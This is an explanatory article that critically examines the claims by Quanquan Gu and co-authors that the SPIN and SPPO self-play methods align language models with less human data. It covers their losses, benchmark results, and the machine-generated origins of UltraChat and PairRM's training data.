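# Quanquan Gu's claims about aligning language models with less human data, and the criticisms

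## What has Quanquan Gu claimed about self-play and human data?

Quanquan Gu is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), whose research includes training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He and his co-authors have argued that such a model can improve by training against its own earlier outputs. Developers could then align a model (train it to answer as its users and makers want) while relying less on expensive human annotation.

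The argument rests on two methods from 2024 that use self-play, in which a model's opponent in training is itself or an earlier version of itself. The idea comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which became stronger than any human at Go by playing against itself. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which trains a model to favour the answers in an existing dataset over its own. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPPO, which trains a model on its own answers after a second, much smaller model has scored them. Gu is the last-named author of both papers, and he makes most of the claims jointly with his co-authors.

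Gu's own page lists him as an associate professor of computer science and leader of the UCLA Artificial General Intelligence Lab. In February 2024, *AGI Blueprint?* (Koylan, 2024), an enthusiastic article on the technology site HackerNoon, described him as director of AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Gu's page does not currently mention the ByteDance position.

### Learning from examples and from preferences

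A language model starts out by learning to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. At that point it can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers assemble prompts with good example answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. If *x* is a prompt, *y* its example answer and $p_\theta(y|x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that answer, SFT adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

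$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

where the expectation is an average over the dataset. The loss reaches its minimum when the model's answers have the same distribution as the dataset's. SFT is therefore imitation, and nothing in the formula tells the model which answers to avoid.

Preference data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with each pair labeled to show which answer is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these labels to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to earn high scores. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, partly to prevent it from repeating a few stock answers that happen to score well. Some developers use a strong AI system instead of people to label the pairs.

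Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, does without the separate reward model. For a prompt with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_w|x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l|x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its starting point. Training widens the gap in probability between the better answer and the worse one, measured relative to the starting model. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it still needs labelled pairs.

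Those labels are expensive because someone has to write the example answers or choose between two candidates, and do it carefully, since the model will learn the mistakes too. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field, describes both kinds of data as very expensive to make and adds that the approach will not scale indefinitely, because models are approaching or passing human ability in some of the work. *ALMA* (2024), a paper from Meta's FAIR laboratory, says that alignment usually requires millions of human annotations, unless developers use data from a model that has already been aligned.

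Gu and his co-authors measure their success mainly on three benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, averaged a model's scores on a fixed set of tests with answer keys, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions). MT-Bench uses two-turn conversations, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when SPIN appeared, scores each answer out of 10. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model compares the tested model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. The length-controlled win rate adjusts that share for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

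### The claims, from the mildest to the strongest

The mildest claim is that a weak model can "improve itself without acquiring additional human annotated data". Chen and colleagues pose this as a question at the start of their paper and answer yes. By "additional" they mean data "beyond the fine-tuning dataset".

Their main experiment began with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a seven-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT on UltraChat200k, a set of about 200,000 chatbot dialogues. More SFT on the same dialogues left its scores flat or lowered them. SPIN, using 50,000 of those dialogues, raised the model's Open LLM Leaderboard average from 58.14 to 63.16 and its MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.78. The comparison suggests that SPIN can improve a model using data on which further SFT no longer helps. This is a fairly modest claim about getting more out of existing data, and the gain requires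 extra computation because each round of SPIN means generating new answers and training again. Koylan passed on a remark by Teknium, a co-founder of the AI company Nous Research, who thought the repeated training expensive but worth it.

Chen and colleagues also write that SPIN can do without "an expert annotator", whether a person or a more capable model such as GPT-4. They contrast it with two other 2023 projects. One used self-generated data but needed a right-or-wrong signal for each answer. The other used a weaker model to guide the training of a stronger one, so it needed two models. SPIN needs neither because it always treats the dataset's answer as better than the model's own, so nobody has to judge answers once training starts.

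That description of the procedure is accurate. The same paper also describes the model as improving "without requiring any direct supervision", which is an overstatement. SPIN doesn't need annotators to compare answers, but it still needs someone to supply a fixed good answer to every prompt, and those answers are the supervision in supervised fine-tuning.

#### Beating DPO

Chen and colleagues make their strongest claim about SPIN and DPO in the abstract of their paper, where they report that SPIN can "even outperform" models trained with DPO on extra preference data from GPT-4. In the introduction, they call the results "comparable" to those of models that had learned from an additional 62,000 preference pairs. The SPIN project page describes the first round of training, iteration 0, as "on par" with DPO. These statements are compatible, since later rounds may outperform DPO even if the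 first only matched it, and "can outperform" means better results on some benchmarks, not necessarily all.

The rival model's labels came from GPT-4, so a win over it is evidence that SPIN can do without GPT-4's judgements. The comparison doesn't show whether SPIN could match a model trained on a comparable number of careful human judgements. Koylan blurred this distinction by explaining DPO to readers as a method in which people painstakingly rate answers, which is often true but was not the case here.

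#### Human-level performance

Chen and colleagues end the abstract with the broadest of the SPIN claims. They present their results as a sign of what self-play can do, "enabling the achievement of human-level performance" in language models that have no expert to play against. The claim can be attributed to Gu individually as well as to his co-authors, because he repeated it when he spoke on SPIN, under the paper's title, at the University of British Columbia (UBC) on 27 February 2024 and at the University of Minnesota on 12 March. Both announcements carry the paper's abstract under his name alone, including that sentence. Zixiang Chen, the paper's first author and Gu's doctoral student, gave a talk with the same title at the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) of the University of Southern California. His abstract keeps the claims about additional data and about DPO but omits the one about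 human-level performance. He may simply have wanted a shorter abstract, but an author could evidently leave that sentence out without losing the substance of the work.

The sentence could mean that SPIN has shown human-level performance or that self-play may deliver it some day. Only the second reading fits the evidence, since an average of 63.16 on tests with answer keys and a score of 6.78 out of 10 from GPT-4 do not compare the model with people. The phrase "human-level performance" is apt in a narrower, theoretical sense. Chen and colleagues prove that their training objective reaches its optimum only when the model's answers match the distribution of the target data, so if people wrote that data, the method reaches human level and stops there. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives*, an explainer from a company that makes data-labelling tools, points out this limit. AlphaGo Zero had no such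 limit, because the rules of Go determine who has won regardless of how humans play.

#### No supervision from stronger models

Wu and colleagues make a different claim about SPPO. They write that it does well "without additional external supervision", such as responses or preferences, from GPT-4 or other stronger language models. SPIN needed an example answer to each prompt, but SPPO uses only the prompts, about 60,000 of them, from UltraFeedback, a dataset that also contains answers and GPT-4's ratings of them. Wu and colleagues report that training on those prompts alone brought a version of Mistral-7B to a length-controlled win rate of 28.53% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and a version of Llama-3-8B to 38.77%.

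These models are small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and winning more than a third of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo was a striking result for one of them in 2024. That result makes this the strongest of the claims in practical terms, because it suggests that a developer with no access to a better model and no budget for example answers could still make good progress. However, the claim depends heavily on the word "stronger", because SPPO does have a judge, a preference model called PairRM with 0.4 billion parameters, and the paper makes an exception for a small reward model.

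### "No new human data" and "no human data"

These claims all concern the additional data a developer would otherwise need. Gu and his co-authors do not claim that a model can learn to answer well with no human data at all, though this qualification is easy to omit. According to a summary on Hugging Face under the SPIN paper's title, UCLA researchers had proven that models can improve "with data only produced by original model". A few lines later, the summary describes the initial round of SFT on all 200,000 UltraChat dialogues.

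How much human data SPIN needs depends on where the counting starts. Chen and colleagues count from a model that has already been through SFT, and from there SPIN needs no new annotation. The *ALMA* team counts from a pretrained Llama 3 model with no alignment training, and reports using only 9,000 labelled examples: 5,000 for SFT and 4,000 to train a judge. Counted that way, SPIN uses the 200,000 dialogues that went into its starting model, 50,000 of which it reuses. Both counts are valid. A company that already has a good SFT dataset will care about the first, and a group starting in a language or specialist field without one will care about the second.

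SPPO starts even further along, since both of its base models had already had instruction training from their makers. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that SPPO also needs prompts from an existing dataset and an external reward model to label preferences. The paper proposes a method meant to remove both. The model plays invented characters, generates questions they might ask, produces pairs of answers and then ranks the pairs itself. This comes much closer to "no human data" than anything Gu and his co-authors have claimed, but a model has to be able to follow instructions before it can play a character on request, and it will have learned that from data someone supplied.

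SPIN and SPPO both aim to replace human preference labels. SPIN uses a rule instead, and SPPO uses labels from PairRM. Machine-generated data is less established as a substitute for human preference data than for human-written SFT examples. According to RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, a lecture on current practice, machine-generated examples have largely displaced human ones in SFT because at scale they are better than what most people write. For preference data, academic studies find that AI labels do about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

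Throughout their paper, Chen and colleagues call the example answers in SPIN's dataset "human-annotated", and in describing the method they refer to responses "generated by humans". But the answers come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI's models generated.

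## How does SPIN work, and where does its training data come from?

SPIN starts from a model that has already been through SFT, and it can reuse the dataset from that stage. In each round of training, the current model writes its own answer to every prompt. A copy of the model then trains on pairs of answers, with the dataset's answer as the good example and the model's own answer as the bad one. The copy becomes the current model for the next round.

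Chen and colleagues describe this as a game. The opponent is the old model, which writes answers meant to pass for the dataset's, and the main player is the new model, which is trained to tell the two apart. This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake data, such as images, and another learns to spot it.

### The loss and its kinship with DPO

To tell the answers apart, the main player needs a score, *f*, that is high for the dataset's answers and low for the old model's. The next step is to find a model whose answers earn high scores, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the old model. This problem has an exact solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $\exp(f/\lambda)$. Read backwards, the solution gives the score as $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the new probability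 divided by the old one, give or take a constant. SPIN therefore needs no separate scoring model. It writes the score in terms of the new model and carries out both steps at once, by minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y|x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'|x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'|x)}\right)\right].$$

Here *y* is the dataset's answer, *y′* is the old model's answer, and $\theta_t$ are the old model's parameters. The loss $\ell(t) = \log(1+e^{-t})$ falls as the gap between the two terms grows. Chen and colleagues also considered a linear loss, but training with it could drive the score of the model's own answers towards minus infinity.

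The smaller $\lambda$ is, the further the new model can move from the old one in a single round. At the start of a round the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the dataset's answer and halves that of the model's own. With $\lambda = 2$ the loss drops to 0.06, which leaves little to gain from further change. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it drops only to 0.63, so there is still a lot to gain. The loss depends only on the relative size of the two ratios, so it can fall even if the dataset's answer becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the model's own answer falls by a larger factor.

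Since $\log(1+e^{-t}) = -\log\sigma(t)$, this is the DPO loss with the dataset's answer as the preferred one, the old model's answer as the rejected one, and the old model as the reference. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on NVIDIA's toolkit for aligning models, describes an implementation that builds these pairs, runs DPO on them, updates the reference model and repeats.

Chen and colleagues nonetheless call SPIN and DPO "fundamentally different". DPO begins with a statistical model of how people choose between answers and fits it to a set of labelled comparisons. SPIN aims to match a dataset, is designed to run over repeated rounds, and allows other loss functions. These differences in motivation are real, but in practice it matters more that SPIN always treats the dataset's answer as the preferred one.

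The rule can be wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that the dataset's answer to some prompts may be no better than the model's, or even partly worse, which makes the training signal misleading. This probably happens more often as the model improves.

### Why training should stop at the data

The proof that SPIN's optimum lies at the dataset's distribution assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces that distribution exactly. Once the model matches the distribution, *y* and *y′* are interchangeable. Any change that widens the gap for one pair then narrows it for the same pair with the answers swapped, and because $\ell$ is convex, the average loss cannot fall below its starting value of log 2. If the distributions differ, the loss can still fall for some value of $\lambda$.

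A further theorem gives the size of each step. If training finds the true minimum of the loss, and the model is flexible enough to represent the result, then

$$p_{\mathrm{new}}(y|x) \propto p_{\mathrm{old}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y|x)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Answers that the model gives too rarely, compared with the dataset, become more likely, and answers that it gives too often become less likely.

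Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The dataset gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the model gives each 50% of the time. With $\lambda = 2$ the exponent is one half, so each answer's new weight is the square root of the product of its old probability and its probability in the data. That is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.632$ for A and $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.316$ for B. Dividing each weight by their sum gives about 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B. The next round gives 0.74 and 0.26, and the one after that 0.77 and 0.23. The model keeps approaching 0.8 and 0.2 in smaller and smaller steps, without passing them.

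We use $\lambda = 2$ here only for illustration. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for their first three iterations and 5.0 for the last. At 0.1 the exponent is 10, and one exact update would take the model from even odds to more than a million to one in favour of A, far beyond the 4 to 1 in the data. The next update would overshoot even further in the other direction. Li and colleagues prove that SPIN approaches the data steadily, but their proof requires a value of at least 1 (they write it as $\beta$), so it doesn't cover the usual setting of 0.1.

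The real runs didn't oscillate like this, presumably because two passes over the data at a very low learning rate end long before the loss reaches its exact minimum. The theorems identify the point at which SPIN has nothing left to learn, but they don't show that the paper's training was moving smoothly towards it. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) attributes instability between iterations to the form of the loss itself.

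### Results on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face made the starting model by training Mistral-7B for one epoch (one pass through the data) on UltraChat200k. Chen and colleagues picked their 50,000 dialogues at random and kept only the first exchange of each. Iteration 0 used 50,000 pairs of answers. Iterations 1 to 3 each used 100,000, combining new pairs with those from the previous iteration. By the paper's timings, the four iterations took about 36 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, including less than six hours to generate the answers.

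| Model | Average of six tests | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| One more epoch of SFT | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |
| SPIN, iteration 0 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, iteration 1 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, iteration 2 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
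| SPIN, iteration 3 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |

The DPO model started from the same SFT model and used preference pairs from UltraFeedback. SPIN scored half a point lower than the DPO model after iteration 0 and higher from iteration 1 onwards.

More than three quarters of the rise in the average score came from two benchmarks, GSM8K, which rose by 12 points, and TruthfulQA, which rose by 11. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across dozens of subjects, fell by about a point. This would make sense if SPIN mostly changes how a model uses the knowledge it already has, since the model had already been trained on all of these dialogues and had no new facts to learn from them.

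The comparisons with ordinary training are the most convincing part of the experiment. Besides the extra epoch of SFT in the table, Chen and colleagues did a separate SFT run starting from Mistral-7B itself, and its second and third epochs added no more than a point. They also tried extending iteration 0 instead of moving on to iteration 1, but the scores levelled off after about two epochs and never reached those of iteration 1. So the model's own answers are useful as bad examples, and replacing them with fresh ones helps once the model has changed.

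The gains shrink with each iteration, from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and finally 0.19. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was reaching its limit. They may be right, but they also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its original value for the last two iterations and raised $\lambda$ fiftyfold for the last one. Both changes make the model's updates smaller, so a small final gain would be expected even if the model were not near its limit.

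They then trained the finished SPIN model for two epochs with DPO on the same 62,000 GPT-4-rated pairs. The average rose to 64.05, according to the paper, although the six scores printed beside that figure average 64.74. The TruthfulQA score alone rose five points. On this evidence, SPIN does not make preference data redundant, because training on GPT-4's ratings still improved a model that had been through all four iterations.

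### Who wrote the "human" answers?

Chen and colleagues say that UltraChat's dialogues were "produced using OpenAI's Turbo APIs", the interfaces through which developers send requests to OpenAI's models. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), who created the dataset, explain in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* that they had two copies of ChatGPT talk to each other, one as the user and the other as the assistant. Their abstract says the dataset "does not involve human queries".

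ChatGPT wrote most of the opening questions too. It proposed 30 broad topics, then 30 to 50 subtopics for each, then ten questions for each subtopic, and then ten more based on each of those questions. It also wrote instructions for 20 types of writing task. For a third group of dialogues, Ding and colleagues took 10,000 passages from a large collection of web pages and had ChatGPT write five instructions about each one. People designed the scheme, wrote the prompts that steered the two models and devised a few templates for joining an instruction to a passage, but they did not write the answers.

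GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the dialogues, according to *ZEPHYR* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind SPIN's starting model. Some versions of the objection to SPIN mistakenly name GPT-4, which rated the answers in UltraFeedback. The correction weakens the objection only slightly, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was still much stronger than the model learning from it. Tunstall and colleagues list its MT-Bench score as 7.94, and SPIN's starting model scored 5.94.

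Tunstall and colleagues, who prepared the answers that Chen and colleagues call human-annotated, describe SFT on UltraChat as "distilled" supervised fine-tuning, meaning that a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. They present it as part of a recipe that "requires no human annotation".

The wording of the answers shows that they came from a language model. Tunstall and colleagues found that a model trained on the full dataset tended to begin answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They filtered out many such responses while cutting the dataset from 1.47 million dialogues to about 200,000, but similar phrases remained. One sample prompt in the SPIN paper is about how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of its neighbours. The "ground truth" answer begins "I do not have access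 to the latest economic data", which a person who didn't know the answer would be unlikely to write.

Before SPIN, the model answered the Horsham question by referring to "the given material", although the prompt contained none. After iteration 2, it opened with a disclaimer much like the dataset's, then gave precise growth forecasts for Horsham and the surrounding region, supposedly from a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC. It had learned to admit ignorance like the chatbot better than it had learned to avoid unsupported claims. The model did better on another prompt, which included a short passage and asked whether two addresses in Bonn were the same place. It wrongly said yes before SPIN and after iteration 0, but correctly said no after iteration 1.

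### New human data, or more from a stronger model?

In this experiment, SPIN got more out of answers that a stronger model had already supplied. It did not replace human data, because the experiment had no human-written answers or human preference labels. The comparison with DPO has the same limitation. Both models had learned from GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, and the DPO model had also learned from GPT-4's ratings, so the comparison was between two amounts of machine supervision. Human judgement did enter indirectly, since OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5-Turbo with human feedback.

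Chen and colleagues could best reply that none of this affects the method. Their central claim is about *additional* data, and SPIN did improve the model without any new labels. The loss also doesn't depend on who wrote *y*. In the instructions for SPIN's code, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) tell users who want to try another dataset just to convert it to the same format, so a company with 50,000 good answers from its own staff could use those. Chen and colleagues also disclosed where UltraChat came from, so at worst they described the experiment in terms that fit the theory better than the data.

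This reply is right about what SPIN can accept as input, but the experiment doesn't show whether SPIN would gain as much from human answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo writes in a fairly uniform style, which the starting model had already learned to imitate, so the remaining differences between *y* and *y′* may often have been differences in quality. Answers by many different people would vary in tone, length and care. A model could learn to tell them from its own by their surface features, and SPIN would count even a person's hasty answer as better than the model's. These doubts are untested, but an experiment with human-written answers could settle them.

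### The ceiling

Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their closing discussion that a fixed target distribution "inherently imposes a ceiling" on the model's performance. With UltraChat as the target, their theory implies that this ceiling is the level of GPT-3.5-Turbo's filtered answers rather than human level.

Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion by treating SPIN as adversarial imitation learning, a technique used in robotics and other fields when a learner has examples of an expert's behaviour but no reward to measure its own performance. One part of the system learns a reward that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the other changes the learner's behaviour to increase that reward. In SPIN, the dataset's answers are the expert's behaviour, and the reward is the score *f* that the loss computes from the new and old models. Li and colleagues show that, under the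 conditions of their proof, SPIN shrinks the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the dataset's answers and the model's. With $\lambda = 2$, for example, each exact round at least halves the divergence.

On this view, SPIN pursues the same goal as SFT by a different method, so existing self-play methods cannot keep improving a model indefinitely. Li and colleagues support this with an experiment on SPIF, their variant of SPIN. Over six iterations with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the average score on four benchmarks rose at first and levelled off after the third iteration. This fits the theory, but a plateau could have other causes, and the experiment tested SPIF, not SPIN.

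The ceiling is on how closely the model can match the dataset, which benchmark scores measure only roughly. A seven-billion-parameter model may also stop short of the ceiling because it can't reproduce its target exactly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a target that changes during training might take a model past the ceiling, perhaps even to a "super-human level". But a changing target requires some way to decide which new answers are better than the old ones, and SPIN's main attraction is that it doesn't need one.

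## How does SPPO work, and is its judge outside supervision?

SPPO has no example answers to imitate, so it avoids the limit that such answers place on SPIN. Each round trains the model on its own latest answers, so the target changes as the model does. PairRM, the small preference model, determines which of those answers count as better, so the quality of its judgements limits how good the method can be.

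### A game without scores

Two copies of a language model answer the same prompt, and a judge estimates the probability that one answer is preferable to the other. Each copy's objective is to win as often as possible. Their win rates add up to 100%, so one rises only when the other falls. At a Nash equilibrium, neither copy can raise its win rate by changing only its own way of answering prompts. No rival model could win more than half of its comparisons, on average, against a model at equilibrium.

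Standard RLHF gives every answer a single score. It usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer *y* beats answer *y′* is $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, where *r* is the score. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A's score must be higher than C's, so A must usually beat C.

Users' combined preferences can form a cycle even when each user's preferences are consistent. Suppose one third of users rank a short answer first, a detailed one second and a funny one last. Another third rank the detailed answer first, the funny one second and the short one last. The remaining third rank the funny answer first, the short one second and the detailed one last. Two thirds of users then prefer short to detailed, two thirds prefer detailed to funny, and two thirds prefer funny to short. No set of scores can reproduce that pattern.

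The conference version of *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1969 study in which the psychologist Amos Tversky found inconsistencies even in individual people's choices. It also cites work from 2023 in which predicting preferences between pairs directly was more accurate than using Bradley–Terry scores.

### One round of training

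The model writes five answers to each prompt. PairRM estimates the probability that each answer beats each of the five, including itself, and the average of these probabilities is the answer's estimated win rate, *P*. An answer that beats the other four with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and ties with itself at 0.5, has a *P* of 0.7. SPPO trains the model on only the two answers that PairRM scores highest and lowest.

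The theory behind SPPO comes from a standard algorithm for solving games, which multiplies the probability of each answer by $\exp(\eta P)$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Rescaling exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so Wu and colleagues replace the logarithm of the rescaling factor with $\eta/2$. For each answer they then minimise

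$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y|x)} - \eta\left(P-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2,$$

where $p_{\theta_t}$ is the model at the start of the round. The loss is zero when the change in the answer's log-probability equals $\eta(P-\tfrac{1}{2})$. An answer that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability.

With $\eta = 1$, a *P* of 0.7 gives a target of 0.2, which multiplies the answer's probability by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. A *P* of 0.3 multiplies it by about 0.82. If these were the only two possible answers and each started at 50%, their target probabilities would be 61% and 41%, which add up to 102% because of the shortcut. Exact rescaling would give 60% and 40%, so the shortcut adds little error at this setting.

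The DPO and SPIN losses can fall even when both answers in a pair become less likely. SPPO gives each answer its own target, so a winning answer should become more likely in absolute terms. Wu and colleagues consider this an advantage over pairwise losses.

Real runs use a far larger step. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that keeps most of SPPO's recipe, sets $\eta$ to 1,000. With a *P* of 0.7, the target is then a rise of 200 in log-probability, which is often impossible. For example, an answer of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability of 0.6, has a log-probability of about −153, so even making the answer certain would raise it by only about 153.

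At this setting, the target is better understood as a direction in which to push the model, and training stops well before the model reaches the target. When a round begins, the log-ratio is zero and the push is proportional to $P-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so an answer with a *P* of 0.9 gets twice the push of one with 0.7. SPPO therefore uses PairRM's confidence as well as its choice of winner, and an overconfident judge will distort the training even when it picks the right answer.

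SPPO requires modest computation. Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that each round with Llama-3-8B took about 66 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, including about 49 minutes to generate and judge the answers.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Wu and colleagues prove that their ideal algorithm approaches the Nash equilibrium. They assume that every round finds the exact solution, and they set $\eta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where *T* is the planned number of rounds. The remaining distance from equilibrium then shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

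The theorem is about the average of the models from all rounds. To use that average, a developer would have to store every model and pick one at random for each answer. But the published scores are for single models, and the best come from the third round.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists SPPO among the methods whose latest model can circle the equilibrium without settling there. This can happen when preferences are circular. Suppose that short answers always beat detailed ones, detailed answers always beat funny ones, and funny answers always beat short ones. Suppose also that the model gives short answers half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. Funny answers have the highest win rate, 62.5%, because they beat the common short ones, so the next round makes them more frequent. Once funny answers are common, detailed answers become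 more frequent because they beat them, and then short answers do again. At equilibrium, each style would appear a third of the time.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is a "magnet", a reference model that each update pulls the current model towards. With a fixed magnet, the latest model does settle, but at the equilibrium of a slightly different game. They then periodically replace the magnet with the current model, and prove that repeating this leads to the equilibrium of the original game.

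Their experiments also support the broader case for self-play. After three rounds with Gemma-2B, a small Google model, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to those of the SFT model in 79.5% of safety comparisons. It preferred the answers of a model trained on the same number of prompts without self-play in only 30.1%, and more than half of those comparisons were ties. General ability improved only slightly. Four rounds with a Llama-3-8B model raised its average on a harder version of the Open LLM Leaderboard from 33.16 to 33.95.

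The objection is correct in theory, but it probably has little to do with how SPPO's released models behave. Three rounds are too few to reveal a cycle, and a step size of 1,000 is far from the small steps in the theorem. The theorem is better read as the reason for choosing this loss than as a guarantee about any model trained with it. Even a perfect run would only reach the equilibrium of PairRM's preferences, which may differ from human preferences.

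### How much of the gain comes from the loss?

Wu and colleagues started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used a third of the UltraFeedback prompts in each round. Iterative versions of DPO and of identity preference optimization (IPO), a related method that does not rely on Bradley–Terry scores, used the same judge and the same procedure for generating answers as SPPO, and differed only in the loss. Comparing SPPO with them therefore separates the effect of its loss from that of its judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

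| Model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SPPO | 17.11 | 24.79 | 26.89 | 28.53 |
| Mistral-7B, iterative DPO | 17.11 | 23.81 | 24.23 | 22.30 |
| Mistral-7B, iterative IPO | 17.11 | 23.78 | 21.08 | 20.06 |
| Llama-3-8B, SPPO | 22.92 | 31.73 | 35.15 | 38.77 |

SPPO raised the Mistral model's win rate by 11.4 points and the Llama model's by almost 16. But after one round with Mistral, all three losses had raised the win rate by more than six points, and their results were within about a point of each other. Iterative DPO's best gain was 7.1 points, over 60% of SPPO's 11.4. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore came from having the model generate answers and PairRM choose between them, which any of these losses can use.

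SPPO's own contribution appears in the later rounds, when it kept improving while DPO and IPO got worse. By the third round, it led DPO by 6.2 points. Part of that lead may reflect differences in tuning, since a public model from the company Snorkel, trained with three rounds of iterative DPO and the same judge, reached 26.39%, about two points below SPPO.

The comparison also gives little support to the idea that SPPO performs better because it can handle circular preferences, since IPO also drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and did worse than DPO. SPPO's separate target for each answer is a more likely explanation, though these runs do not isolate its effect.

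### Who trained the judge?

PairRM takes a prompt and two answers and estimates which answer is better. It is built on DeBERTa-v3-large, a Microsoft model for analysing text, and is less than a tenth the size of the models it judges. LLM-Blender, the research project that produced PairRM, lists six training datasets on the model's documentation page and describes them all as "human-preference datasets". Two are from OpenAI, one is from Anthropic, and one contains conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between chatbots. The other two are a dataset with "synthetic" in its name and UltraFeedback.

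UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4, not people. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a dataset of 255,864 answers by language models to 63,967 instructions. GPT-4 rated every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique of each. The ratings yield 340,025 comparisons between pairs of answers, and the paper's table lists the annotator as AI.

So PairRM learned to judge answers partly from GPT-4's preferences, which UltraFeedback contains. This is directly relevant to Wu and colleagues' claim, unchanged in the conference version, that they used no supervision from stronger models, because they count preferences as supervision.

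SPPO's prompts also come from UltraFeedback, so PairRM had probably already been trained on GPT-4's ratings of other models' answers to many of them. SPPO discarded those ratings, but they could still influence it through PairRM. AlpacaEval's judge is also a GPT-4 model, so some of the measured gain may come from learning GPT-4's preferences in particular.

This objection is an inference from PairRM's documentation and the UltraFeedback paper. LLM-Blender does not give each dataset's share of the training, so GPT-4's influence on PairRM could be large or small. Retraining PairRM without UltraFeedback and running SPPO again would measure that influence.

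Wu and colleagues also have a reasonable defence of their wording. SPPO sends no requests to GPT-4, and a developer can download PairRM and use it without access to any stronger model. They name the judge and its size in their abstract, and they make their exception for a small reward model. The wording is accurate if supervision means only what SPPO itself requests during training, but misleading if readers conclude that no stronger model helped decide which answers SPPO should reinforce.

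PairRM is still outside supervision in the ordinary sense, though, because a separate model trained on other people's data determines which answers become more likely. Much of that data appears to consist of real human choices, so SPPO needs less new annotation partly because it reuses labels people had already produced for other projects. This reduces the work for the next developer, but only where such labels already exist.

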